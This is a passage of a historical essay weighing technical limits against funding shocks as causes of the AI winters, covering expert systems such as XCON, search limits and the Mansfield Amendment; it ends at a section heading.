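# Technical Limits or Funding Shocks: What Caused the AI Winters, and What That Implies for Today's Boom

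## The two AI winters and the two explanations

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI), and confidence in it, fall sharply and stay low for years. Most histories count two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 into the 1990s, though writers disagree about the dates. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, ends the later winter in the mid-1990s. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), says the later winter lasted two decades and denies that the earlier one happened.

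Some writers attribute the two AI winters to technical limits. They argue that programs that worked on small test problems failed on real ones, and that funders withdrew because the results had stopped. Others blame events outside the laboratory, including a law, a critical government review, a change of priorities at a defence agency and a cheaper rival computer. The distinction matters for the AI boom of 2026 because the warning signs of stalled technical progress differ from those of a loss of funding.

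### Symbolic AI and its main funder

The field took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, for which the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500. Its organisers started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing. For the next three decades the dominant approach was symbolic AI, in which programs reason by applying explicit rules to symbols. An early program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in formal logic.

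Such a program usually works by search. It starts from what it has, applies every permitted step, and looks through the results for one that reaches the goal. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of steps needed, which researchers call combinatorial explosion. If each position allows ten moves, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five moves and ten billion of ten moves. A rival approach, networks of simulated neurons that learn from examples, had lost most of its standing in computer science by the mid-1970s.

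American researchers wrote much of their software in Lisp, a programming language that John McCarthy developed from 1958. Lisp represents formulas, plans and its own programs as lists, which makes it convenient for manipulating symbols, while other languages of the time were built around numbers. In the 1980s several companies sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run the language efficiently.

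The boom of that decade rested on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hand-written if-then rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, wrote draft rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake to the rules that caused it and asked the specialists for a correction. The best-known example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed to turn customers' orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers into workable configurations. Its first release had 480 rules. According to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, the company boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. The common complaint about expert systems was that they were brittle, meaning they tended to fail badly on cases their rules did not cover.

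Most of the American research money came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, which became DARPA in 1972), a defence department agency that opened a computing office in 1962. Haigh describes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, how ARPA backed well-connected groups, chiefly at MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or a requirement for specific results. At MIT, about a third of the $2.3 million annual budget of Project MAC, a programme on shared computing, went to AI on these terms.

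### Chronology, 1956–1993

The table puts the disputed events in order, with a few milestones around them. Most of the dates come from the National Research Council.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop |
| 1958 | McCarthy begins work on Lisp |
| 1962 | ARPA opens its computing office |
| 1965 | Stanford researchers start DENDRAL, an early expert system for chemistry |
| 1966 | The ALPAC committee criticises machine translation, and American funding for it dries up |
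| 1969 | Congress passes the Mansfield Amendment, restricting military research money |
| 1971 | ARPA starts a five-year programme on speech understanding |
| 1973 | The Lighthill report criticises AI research in Britain |
| 1974–1980 | Usual dates of the first winter |
| 1976 | DARPA lets the speech programme end without the planned follow-on |
| 1981 | Japan commits money to the Fifth Generation project, a plan for reasoning computers |
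| 1983 | DARPA announces Strategic Computing, a ten-year, $1 billion programme |
| 1984 | "The Dark Ages of AI" panel |
| 1987 | The Lisp machine market collapses; DARPA abandons its autonomous land vehicle; usual start of the second winter |
| 1992 | The Fifth Generation project ends |
| 1993 | Strategic Computing ends |

Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973, but the Mansfield Amendment is section 203 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (19 November 1969). The four-year difference matters for determining whether the law or the Lighthill report came first.

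### The 1984 panel and the phrase "AI winter"

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence held its 1984 meeting in Austin, Texas, in the middle of the expert-systems boom. Panelists at one session discussed whether expectations had risen too high, and McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened the session by describing a worst case for five years later. Strategic Computing would collapse "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". The Fifth Generation would go nowhere, and the Japanese government would get out of computing. Every start-up would fail, large companies would lose interest, funding for anything connected with AI would disappear, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects.

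McDermott told the audience that some people already called this prospect the "AI Winter". The phrase echoed "nuclear winter", the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He added that he thought even a milder version of the prospect was unlikely.

The transcript does not support popular retellings, which often credit the warning to Roger Schank of Yale and John McDermott, the designer of XCON, and describe pessimism spreading from researchers to the press and then to funders. McDermott spoke last and disputed the premise. He described four false expectations that customers might hold, about what the systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how often projects succeeded and how rarely a finished system erred. In each case he expected disappointed customers to become better informed and keep paying. Schank did foresee trouble, but he called the press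 "completely and utterly irrelevant". He feared that big companies were filling AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. When those groups fell short, he expected company presidents to complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, even if the technology only needed more time.

Ron Ohlander of DARPA was more optimistic. He expected a shake-out among machine makers and expert-system companies, but with enough successes for government funding to continue.

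Haigh slightly overstates the case in judging that Drew McDermott's apocalypse arrived by the end of the 1980s just as described. DARPA did give up the autonomous vehicle as a flagship project at the end of 1987, and the Fifth Generation ended well short of its goals. Researchers did avoid the term AI in their proposals, as Senator recalls. But the four expert-system companies that Senator names all survived past the 1980s. Buyers took over Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference Corporation in 1999, Teknowledge ceased operating between 2007 and 2010, and Intellicorp sold its assets in 2019. Government funding also shrank but did not disappear. DARPA was still paying for some basic AI research in the mid-1990s, out of an information-sciences budget that fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

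### Less money, fewer researchers, slower progress

Some of the disagreement about the winters comes from the word itself, which people use for three different things.

"AI winter" most often means a drop in funding, but grants, corporate budgets and venture capital need not fall at the same time. According to the National Research Council, US federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, rose every year from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. It was therefore still rising after the Lisp machine market had collapsed. An investor and a university professor could reasonably have dated the start of the second winter several years apart.

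A decline in the number of AI researchers is harder to find in the 1970s. Haigh found that the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the worst years of the first winter. Membership measures interest and cannot show whether the few large laboratories lost staff or contracts, which Haigh acknowledges may have happened. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, he reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and did not bottom out until around 1999. Grants became harder to win, which hurt graduate students and junior researchers, but he found no evidence that established professors left for other fields in large numbers.

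Research can speed up even while funding falls. Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks, which link beliefs by probabilities and update them as evidence arrives, led to an influential book in 1988. Researchers also returned to neural networks, and by 1996 commercial cheque-processing machines were using them to read handwritten digits. Haigh argues that AI became more varied once the dominant approaches had lost their prestige.

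Writers who blame the methods are mostly explaining why symbolic AI slowed down, while those who blame funders are explaining why funding fell. Both could be right about their own subject. The dispute is over whether the slowdown caused the loss of funding.

### Ceilings, shocks and a way to tell them apart

A technical ceiling is a point beyond which a method stops improving on the problems that matter, even if its users spend as much as they can afford at the time. Cheaper computing can lift a ceiling. In the late 1970s, an IBM mainframe took roughly an hour to decode one spoken sentence from a 1,000-word vocabulary. By 1997, ordinary personal computers could take continuous dictation using the same statistical approach. A method that succeeds later may therefore still have hit a real ceiling earlier.

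A funding shock is a fall in funding or sales caused by something other than the method's own performance, such as a law, a change of policy or a cheaper rival product. The collapse of Symbolics, a leading maker of Lisp machines, is a standard example. A cut also counts as a shock when funders make it because they wrongly believe the method has stalled.

These definitions make the two explanations testable. If technical limits caused the winters, work should have stalled even where money continued, whether in another country, another agency or a company laboratory. If funding shocks caused them, funders should have cut work that was still advancing.

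DARPA's speech programme of 1971–1976 shows how the test works and how easily it can mislead. The agency's advisers had set a target of understanding a 1,000-word vocabulary, spoken by a few known speakers without background noise. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest and may have beaten the target. But nobody had fully settled the testing procedure in advance, and some DARPA managers decided that the programme had failed. The agency did not fund the follow-on. By Ohlander's account at the 1984 panel, the cut was a funding shock. He had not been at DARPA at the time and was relying on what colleagues told him. In the transcript by McDermott and colleagues, he said the agency had "sacrificed" the programme to newer things while most of its AI work stayed intact.

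IBM kept funding speech research and made great progress, but its system learned the probabilities of word sequences from a huge body of text, while most of the DARPA teams had tried to build knowledge of language and context into their programs. (One DARPA-funded project at Carnegie Mellon, DRAGON, had pioneered the statistical approach.) IBM's success shows that speech recognition could advance with steady funding. It is weak evidence that hand-built knowledge would have succeeded, and if anything it suggests the opposite. To tell whether a method failed for lack of money, we have to look at how that same method did when funding continued, not just at progress on the problem.

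On a mixed view, missed promises left AI exposed to events that it might otherwise have survived. Haigh comes close to this view in Communications of the ACM when he asks why the field was so vulnerable to government agencies. Early AI was concentrated in a handful of laboratories, needed large, expensive computers, and had few products that might have attracted other sponsors. It depended on persuading rich backers that spectacular success was near. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". For the 1980s, Senator lists brittleness and upkeep costs alongside the arrival of cheaper general-purpose workstations, and concludes that researchers should be careful about their claims.

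The mixed view is attractive, but it can fit almost any evidence unless it yields a distinct prediction. It can fairly be taken to predict that the same outside event should have hurt AI more than neighbouring fields whose researchers had a better record of delivering what they promised. The Mansfield Amendment allows this comparison because it applied to defence research in general, including ARPA's work on computer graphics and networks.

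Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases in the 1980s. Both began as bold ideas in industrial and academic laboratories and reached the market through start-ups with university ties. The database companies thrived, while expert-system companies struggled, Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM, largely because their customers could not build the skills to use the software well. Digital Equipment Corporation, the industry's showcase, had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989. That points towards a ceiling in the strict sense, a method that most of its users could not afford to maintain, which would explain the companies' struggles without an outside shock.

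## The case that AI's methods hit their limits

Writers who blame the methods for the winters see the upkeep of expert systems as the last of several technical obstacles. Early programs had too many possibilities to search, so researchers shrank the problems. The resulting programs lacked the knowledge to handle large problems, so researchers wrote it in by hand. That knowledge was expensive to collect and keep current. Senator attributes the first winter to logic-based programs that could not cope with the scale and variety of real problems.

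### Combinatorial explosion

Suppose a program has b choices at each step and needs d steps to reach its goal. A program that tries every sequence of steps must examine about bᵈ of them, because each step multiplies the number of possibilities by b. With ten choices at each of 20 steps, that is 10²⁰ sequences. A computer checking a million sequences a second, a generous speed for the 1970s, would need about three million years.

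Faster computers only slightly extend how far a program can search. The same machine can finish a ten-step search in just under three hours. A machine 1,000 times as fast could search only three steps further in that time, because each extra step multiplies the work by ten. Reducing the number of choices at each step helps much more. With three choices instead of ten, a 20-step search has about 3.5 billion cases, and the original machine can finish it in under an hour.

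Researchers therefore looked for heuristics, which the National Research Council describes as efficient but fallible rules of thumb. A heuristic steers a program towards promising steps and lets it ignore the rest, which may include the one that would have worked. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon based their General Problem Solver, which first ran in 1957, on heuristics.

Chess programs can shrink their search with alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that a competent opponent would never allow. At best, pruning halves the exponent, so a search of 10²⁰ positions shrinks to roughly 2 × 10¹⁰, and a program can look twice as far ahead in the same time, but the growth is still exponential. John McCarthy (1974), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, noted that chess programs usually erred because they had failed to examine the right line of play, and less often because they had misjudged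 the position at the end of a line.

Early researchers hoped to find heuristics that would work on any subject. According to the ceiling account, only heuristics that drew on knowledge of a particular subject narrowed the search enough, and somebody had to supply that knowledge.

### What NP-completeness added

In the early 1970s the theorists Stephen Cook and Richard Karp gave AI researchers a reason to doubt that cleverer search methods would ever be enough. They identified a class of problems, called NP-complete, whose solutions are quick to check but which nobody knew how to solve quickly. A method counts as quick if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

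One such problem is whether a van can visit 20 towns and return home within a given distance. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. But there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips, and a computer testing a million a second would take about 1,900 years to try them all. The theorists also proved that a quick method for any NP-complete problem would give a quick method for all of them. Many able people had failed to find such a method, so most researchers concluded that it probably did not exist.

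AI researchers then found such problems throughout their field. The researcher Michael Wooldridge, whom Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM, lists problem solving, game playing, planning, learning and reasoning as areas where the key problems seemed to be "NP-complete (or worse)". Haigh concludes that the discovery ended hopes of an ingenious breakthrough and left researchers with methods that worked in some cases but not others.

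Methods of that kind are good enough for many purposes. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and the cases people face in practice may have a structure that makes them easy. A delivery firm also doesn't need the shortest possible route if it can quickly find one nearly as short. Some early researchers had hoped for something close to a general problem solver that would always be both fast and exact. The theory was evidence against such a solver, but not against useful programs for planning deliveries or configuring computers.

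Cook and Karp also published their results too late to explain everything that happened to AI's funding. Congress had already passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969.

### SHRDLU and microworlds

At MIT, Marvin Minsky's students avoided the explosion by writing programs for simple simulated settings, which they called microworlds. The most famous was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis. Its world was a table of coloured blocks and a simulated robot arm that could stack them. A user typed questions and commands in English, and the program replied in English.

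SHRDLU could hold an impressive conversation. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, describes it answering correctly when asked whether anything was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the object supporting it. The program could also answer questions about its earlier actions, point out ambiguities and work out what a pronoun referred to. Winograd achieved this partly by writing each verb as a small program, which closely linked understanding a command to carrying it out.

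The small world made this possible. It had few objects, so there were few possible actions at each step. Words had few meanings, so "pyramid" always meant a block of a certain shape, never a tomb or a fraudulent sales scheme. The program also had a complete and correct description of everything on the table.

None of these conditions holds outside a microworld. Even within one, adding more blocks would have caused trouble, because the number of possible plans grows so quickly. With ten blocks, there are up to 100 ways to move one block onto another or onto the table, and up to 10¹⁰ plans of five moves. With 100 blocks, there are up to 10,000 possible moves and up to 10²⁰ plans of the same length.

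Winograd later criticized his own program. According to Haigh, he said he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that SHRDLU was never robust enough to work reliably even with blocks. He left AI for software design and the study of how people use computers. Wooldridge writes that researchers had hoped SHRDLU's techniques would lead to more general language understanding, but that they did not.

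Winograd's admission goes further than the ceiling account requires, since it means the program struggled even inside its own microworld. He also made it in hindsight, without giving an error rate that others could check. This weakness was common in the field. McCarthy complained in 1974 of what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which a researcher gets a computer to do something new, reports it, and never analyses how the program works. Outsiders reading such papers could not easily tell a general method from a well-prepared demonstration.

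### Machine translation and background knowledge

Machine translation had already followed a similar course. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a system that translated 49 selected Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words. The US government wanted to read Soviet documents, so it paid for much more work of this kind.

A larger vocabulary brought ambiguity. The Russian word *mir*, for example, can mean either "peace" or "world". Both are nouns, so grammar does not settle the choice. A human reader relies on knowledge of the world to tell that two governments would sign a "peace" and that a lake would be the deepest in the "world". A sentence of 20 words with two possible meanings each has more than a million combinations, nearly all of them absurd. People discard the absurd ones without noticing, but a program needs some basis for rejecting them.

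In 1964 the US government set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), seven scientists led by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee concluded in its 1966 report that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. It recommended continued support for some research, including research on better ways to evaluate translations and on tools to help human translators. But American funding for machine translation dried up, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM.

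ALPAC fits the claim that AI's methods hit their limits more closely than any other episode in this history. A committee compared machine translation with human translation and found it worse on every count that mattered to a customer, and funders withdrew. But this happened eight years before the first winter is usually said to have begun, and the damage was largely confined to translation. ARPA went on funding AI generously at MIT and Stanford. Disappointing results could evidently end funding for one kind of AI without causing a winter in the rest.

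Many researchers came to think that programs needed more knowledge rather more than they needed better reasoning. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that insiders who wrote histories of the field agree this was the crucial intellectual shift of the late 1960s and 1970s. Elaine Rich wrote in her 1983 textbook that one of the field's few firm results was that "intelligence requires knowledge". The difficulty was the amount of knowledge required. Minsky proposed in 1974 to organise it into "frames", standard descriptions of familiar objects and events with default values that a program could assume unless told otherwise. The Cyc project later tried to write down everyday knowledge in general. The builders of expert systems were less ambitious and recorded only what a specialist knows about one job.

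### How an expert system used knowledge instead of search

XCON, whose research name was R1, configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and shows how much a program could gain from such knowledge. Its designer, John McDermott, described the task in *R1* (1980). A typical order had about 90 components, and customers often left out parts that the computer needed to run. The program had to add the missing parts and draw diagrams showing technicians where everything went.

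DEC had tried to automate this with conventional programs and failed. In his 1981 article *The Formative Years*, McDermott estimated an average of three possible paths at each of about 1,000 steps. A program searching blindly would have had 3¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences to consider, a number with 478 digits. In DEC's tests, XCON needed an average of only 1,056 rule applications per order, because its rules contained enough knowledge to pick an acceptable next move at nearly every step. It needed trial and error in only one subtask, arranging modules along one of the computer's data channels, and rarely took more than a few attempts.

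One of the rules, simplified from McDermott's English version, runs as follows:

> **If** the program is assigning devices to controllers, a disk drive with two ports has no controller yet, the program has determined which type of controller the drive needs, two controllers of that type have no devices attached, and the program has determined how many devices they can support, **then** assign the drive to both controllers and record that the two are now linked and that each supports one device.

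A separate program, the interpreter, compared the rules with a working memory that described the order and the configuration so far, chose a rule whose conditions all held, and carried out that rule's actions. Those actions changed the working memory, so different rules applied on the next cycle. When two rules applied and one was a special case of the other, the interpreter chose the more specific one.

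McDermott's first version had about 250 rules, took one person three months to build and could configure simple orders correctly. He guessed that it contained about half the knowledge it needed. Over the next five months he showed its output to DEC's specialists and corrected the mistakes they found. The number of rules tripled, which meant that the special cases had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic job.

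Even so, many more special cases followed. In late 1979 six specialists checked XCON's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and DEC put the program into regular use in January 1980. Between May and December, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders it processed. McDermott divided the causes into five roughly equal groups. Two, faulty input and misunderstandings by the person reporting, were not XCON's fault. The other three were errors in its component data, incorrect rules and missing rules. On these figures, roughly one order in four exposed a fault in XCON itself, although people at DEC had expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon.

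McDermott explained that XCON had so far encountered "only a tiny fraction of the set of possible orders". Critics faulted expert systems for this brittleness, but DEC could reduce it by adding knowledge. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of teaching notes, puts the system's accuracy at 95–98% by 1986, after 80,000 orders. The improvement required a much larger program.

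### Why upkeep grew with the rule base

XCON grew about fortyfold in less than a decade. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives its size after seven years, and *Configuring the Computer System*, University of Auckland course notes that cite a 1989 article about DEC's systems, gives a figure for the following year.

| Date | Rules | Stage | Source |
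|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Version that DEC tested | McDermott |
| June 1980 | about 500 | After a complete rewrite | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | In use at all of DEC's US assembly plants | McDermott |
| 1987 | 6,200 | After seven years | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | Late version | University of Auckland |

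The often-quoted figure of 480 rules for the first release includes only configuration-specific rules. The version McDermott described in 1980, before the rewrite, had 772 rules in all.

Not all of this growth is evidence of brittleness. Of the roughly 350 rules that the team added in the second half of 1980, only about 100 filled gaps that problem reports had revealed. The rest gave XCON new abilities, such as planning the layout of a customer's computer room. DEC also extended the program to more of its computers. Still, the numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that a few hundred well-chosen rules are enough to match a highly competent professional. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford researcher who did most to promote expert systems, still insists on that claim, Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM.

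The rules also went out of date. Soloway and colleagues reported that about half of them changed every year, and Wright (1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40–50% of the system's product knowledge changed annually. Wright calls keeping the rules current and consistent the most serious drawback of the approach. For a system of 6,200 rules, that rate means revising 2,500 to 3,100 a year, or at least ten every working day. Expert systems could not learn, so people had to make every change. Even if each change had stayed equally easy, the work would have grown in proportion to the number of rules.

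The changes also became harder, because the rules depended on one another. The course notes from the University of Auckland reproduce a later XCON rule for fitting one type of disk drive into a cabinet. It has 14 conditions, compared with five in the rule above, and some have little to do with the drive. One excludes five models of computer. Others prevent the rule from applying until different rules have dealt with certain other disks and filled the free spaces in other cabinets, so changing those rules risked breaking this one.

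Such dependencies can accumulate faster than the rules themselves. Going from 772 rules to 10,129 is a 13-fold increase, but the number of possible pairs of rules rises about 170-fold. The designers grouped rules by subtask, which kept most rules from affecting one another, so the real burden must have grown more slowly than the number of pairs.

By 1981, McDermott was pleased at how easily new rules could be added to the program, including some for abilities that nobody had planned. But he had also found that adding rules one at a time made the program hard for people to follow. When he and three colleagues rewrote it in 1980, they needed only about two-thirds as many rules, and he already expected that DEC would have to rewrite it again. DEC later adopted a new rule language, RIME, hoping to make the system easier to maintain.

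### Whether XCON was worth the cost

Accounts of how much XCON saved DEC differ. A widely repeated figure is $40 million over six years, or less than $7 million a year. University of Auckland course notes give around $40 million a year, and Haigh gives the same figure for XCON together with a related system. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* and Middlesex University notes give $25 million a year. The two annual figures are compatible if savings grew during the decade, or if the higher one covers more than one system. The six-year figure fits neither, so $40 million should be read as a yearly saving. All the figures seem to come from DEC, which had an interest in advertising its success.

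Even if the true savings were much smaller, XCON probably paid for itself. At $200,000 a year each, which is surely too high, the 59 people maintaining DEC's expert systems in 1989 would have cost the company about $12 million that year.

XCON therefore suggests that few companies could profit from expert systems, but it is poor evidence that the systems did not work. DEC sold expensive computers in a vast number of combinations, and a mistake in an order could delay delivery for weeks. A company that saved a tenth as much could not have afforded a comparable staff, particularly when, as Haigh notes, a shortage of AI specialists was pushing up wages.

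McDermott also thought he had been lucky in his choice of problem. He and DEC had nearly begun with an older family of computers, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. If they had, he wrote, DEC would probably never have adopted the program. He called the VAX task "a perfect size", difficult enough to be interesting without straining the techniques of the day.

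Other companies did find suitable problems. The Computer Museum's *Expert Systems Wall*, an exhibit of 1985–86, reported several hundred expert systems in industrial use, for tasks from canning soup to planning space missions. But the firms that supplied the tools had difficulty building a business. Many sold "shells", expert systems without rules, for customers to fill with their own knowledge. Senator explains that collecting the knowledge was the main expense, so customers wanted systems that already contained it. Some systems also solved the wrong problem. A program that diagnosed diseases well was of limited help to doctors, who spend little of their time on diagnosis.

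### Three kinds of ceiling

People who say that AI "hit a wall" can mean that the problem was too hard for any method, that one approach had reached its limits, or that computers were still too slow. A funder should respond differently to each of these problems.

If a problem is too hard for any method, more money will not help. Exhaustive search over long sequences is one such problem. As far as anyone could tell in the 1970s, solving every case of an NP-complete problem quickly and exactly was another. This kind of limit cannot explain why programs did badly at the tasks funders cared about, such as translating Russian and planning deliveries. People do those tasks every day, so they are possible in some form.

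When one approach to a problem reaches its limit, funders have reason to change the approach but keep funding work on the problem. Reliance on hand-written knowledge is the best candidate for such a limit. It held back machine translation in the 1960s and made expert systems expensive to maintain in the 1980s. Programs that learned from large numbers of examples eventually did much better at both translation and speech recognition. ALPAC was arguably right about the systems of 1966, but the funders who then gave up on machine translation as a whole went further than the committee had recommended.

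If a method fails for lack of computing power, the remedy is to wait for better computers or pay for them. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, described a class of programs that reasoned in many small steps from an explicit body of facts. Such programs might have coped better than XCON with cases nobody had foreseen, but only researchers used them. They were usually too slow for large practical problems, which Bobrow and colleagues blamed on the computers and compilers then available. Chess is a clearer example because the same basic approach later succeeded. In 1974 McCarthy expected that better tree search alone would not produce master-level play, and that programs would also need to recognise patterns as people do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, relying largely on very fast search with special-purpose chips.

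Some shortages of computing power were less serious than they looked. When DEC moved XCON to one of its own VAX computers in 1980, the time to configure an average order rose to about 15 minutes, and the company wanted it below two. Programmers began rewriting the interpreter in a faster language, and early timings suggested the new version would take about a minute and a half.

The evidence for a ceiling in the 1980s is therefore strongest for rules written and maintained by hand. The evidence for the 1970s is more mixed. General-purpose search had disappointed its inventors, and language programs lacked knowledge, but faster machines were still improving results in chess.

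### McCarthy's reply and the problem of timing

The combinatorial explosion argument owes much of its fame to the Lighthill report of 1973, which used it against AI research in Britain. McCarthy replied in March 1974 that James Lighthill had treated the problem as if it were a recent disappointment. McCarthy wrote that AI researchers had recognised it from the beginning, and that a heuristic was by definition a device for reducing it.

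This is a serious problem for the claim that technical limits caused the winter. If researchers knew about the combinatorial explosion in the 1950s, and ARPA still funded them generously through the 1960s, then the explosion alone cannot explain why money became scarce in the 1970s.

Defenders of the account can answer that researchers knew about the problem but misjudged how well they could control it. McCarthy conceded part of this. He wrote that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems, and that the inventors of some general problem-solving schemes, including the General Problem Solver, had wrongly predicted in print what computers would achieve by certain dates. Simon, for example, expected in 1960 that machines would match the brain's problem-solving abilities "within the next decade". That deadline passed around 1970, shortly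 before the first winter is supposed to have begun.

Missed deadlines explain the timing better than the combinatorial explosion does. They also make the technical-limits account easier to test, because it then depends on what officials knew and why they acted. ALPAC shows that funders could respond directly to poor results, but not that DARPA did so in the 1970s, when the agency also had a new law to obey. McCarthy judged in 1974 that AI had been "only moderately successful", with a rate of solid progress perhaps faster than that of most social sciences and slower than that of many physical sciences. That record might have justified trimming the field's budget, but not suddenly withdrawing its funding.

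The second winter raises the same difficulty. DEC knew by the end of 1980 that XCON made mistakes on unfamiliar orders and that its rules needed constant attention, but the expert-systems boom continued for most of the decade. When the Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987, XCON, the best-known expert system, was still growing, and DEC was still paying for its upkeep.

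## The case that funders and lawmakers cut AI off

Researchers and their sponsors had known about the weaknesses of AI's methods for years before money became scarce, so writers who blame the funders look for something that changed at the time. For the 1970s, they point to the US Congress, which in 1969 restricted what the military could fund, at a time when American AI researchers had almost no other source of funding. For the 1980s, they point to DARPA's cuts to Strategic Computing and the arrival of cheap workstations.

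### One main patron

AI had unusually few alternatives to government money, though the whole computer field relied on it. The National Research Council estimates that the government provided about three-quarters of the field's funding before 1960. IBM staff had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, but the company became less interested, and an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency for basic research, made few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of that went to MIT and Stanford.

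ARPA's arrival had transformed the field. When McCarthy and Minsky started their AI project at MIT in 1957, they had a verbal agreement with the director of a military-funded laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they helped supervise six graduate students. Five years later ARPA opened its computing office and began paying for whole laboratories. Allen Newell recalled that nothing like it "had been in our wildest imaginings". According to the National Research Council, the agency created a two-tier system, with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) at the top and nine other universities below.

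The laboratories also depended on ARPA for their equipment. At Stanford, the agency paid for research on vision and robotics and for a PDP-6, one of the first computers that many people could use at once. A laboratory that lost its contract therefore risked losing both salaries and access to up-to-date machines, and it had almost nothing to sell to replace the money.

### Funding people and not projects

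J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, believed in funding people rather than projects. At MIT, AI research received a third of the Project MAC budget, about $770,000 a year, with few specific objectives attached. Skinner (2012) writes in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, a history of the field, that researchers did not need to write formal proposals. A programme manager formed an impression of who was doing good work, and a telephone call to the right person was usually enough to get the money. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford called this world "paradise".

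Funders and researchers also belonged to a small, closely connected group. Licklider taught at MIT before joining ARPA, where he gave the university large sums. He later returned to MIT to run Project MAC with ARPA's money, and then went back to ARPA for a second term.

ARPA officials made a military case for AI, but they made it for the programme as a whole. Licklider wrote in 1964 that AI was a key to better command-and-control systems, which help commanders direct their forces. That year ARPA's director told Congress that research on information processing would help with military planning and logistics. Individual researchers seldom had to show that their own projects would help the military. Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, describe the leading laboratories' work during the first 10 to 15 years of ARPA's support as "essentially unfettered by immediate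 applications".

The arrangement was quick and cheap to run, and it let researchers pursue their ideas freely. But it left the laboratories poorly prepared for a sceptical Congress, because researchers had never agreed to specific objectives and so could not easily prove that their work had succeeded.

### The politics behind the Mansfield Amendment

By the late 1960s the Vietnam War had made military money on campus controversial. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* reports that antiwar scientists organised against colleagues who worked closely with the Pentagon, and that students and co-workers challenged those colleagues at conferences and universities. At Stanford, protesters occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days. The university later separated itself from SRI, whose contracts included work on chemical weapons and counter-insurgency.

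Skinner finds that the mass protests never focused on AI, or even on computer science. At MIT, a rumour that protesters would march on the AI laboratory led its staff to put locks on the doors and replace glass panels with bulletproof plastic, but the precautions proved unnecessary.

The leading critic in Congress was Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate. He thought that military agencies had too large a role in academic science and wanted more of the money to go through the NSF. At hearings in 1968 he clashed with John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering. Mansfield was not persuaded by Foster's argument that civilian research under military sponsorship would produce significant military advances and that the Soviet Union might catch up at any moment.

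The restriction became law the following year as section 203 of Public Law 91-121, which authorised military spending for fiscal year 1970. The section barred spending money authorised by the Act on any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The Act authorised about $7.2 billion for military research and development, of which $450 million was for the defence agencies, the group that included ARPA.

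The word "direct" in the test seemed to rule out Foster's argument that basic research would pay off eventually. "Apparent" suggested that an outsider should be able to see the connection. "Specific" made it risky to appeal to the general value of better computers. Because the test applied to every project or study, officials now had to defend each one rather than the programme as a whole.

Section 203 applied to physics, chemistry and the social sciences as well as to AI. It did not mention AI, computing or ARPA, and Congress did not use it to judge whether any field was making progress. In this respect it fits the definition of a funding shock.

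People at the time disagreed about how much the measure would matter. The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) called it the "Fulbright Amendment", after J. William Fulbright, the Arkansas senator who had introduced it. Harvard had received $4.2 million in defence contracts the previous year, mostly for research with no direct military application. Taken literally, the rule would have ended most of that work, but the newspaper predicted that it probably would not.

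### Congress loosened the rule within a year

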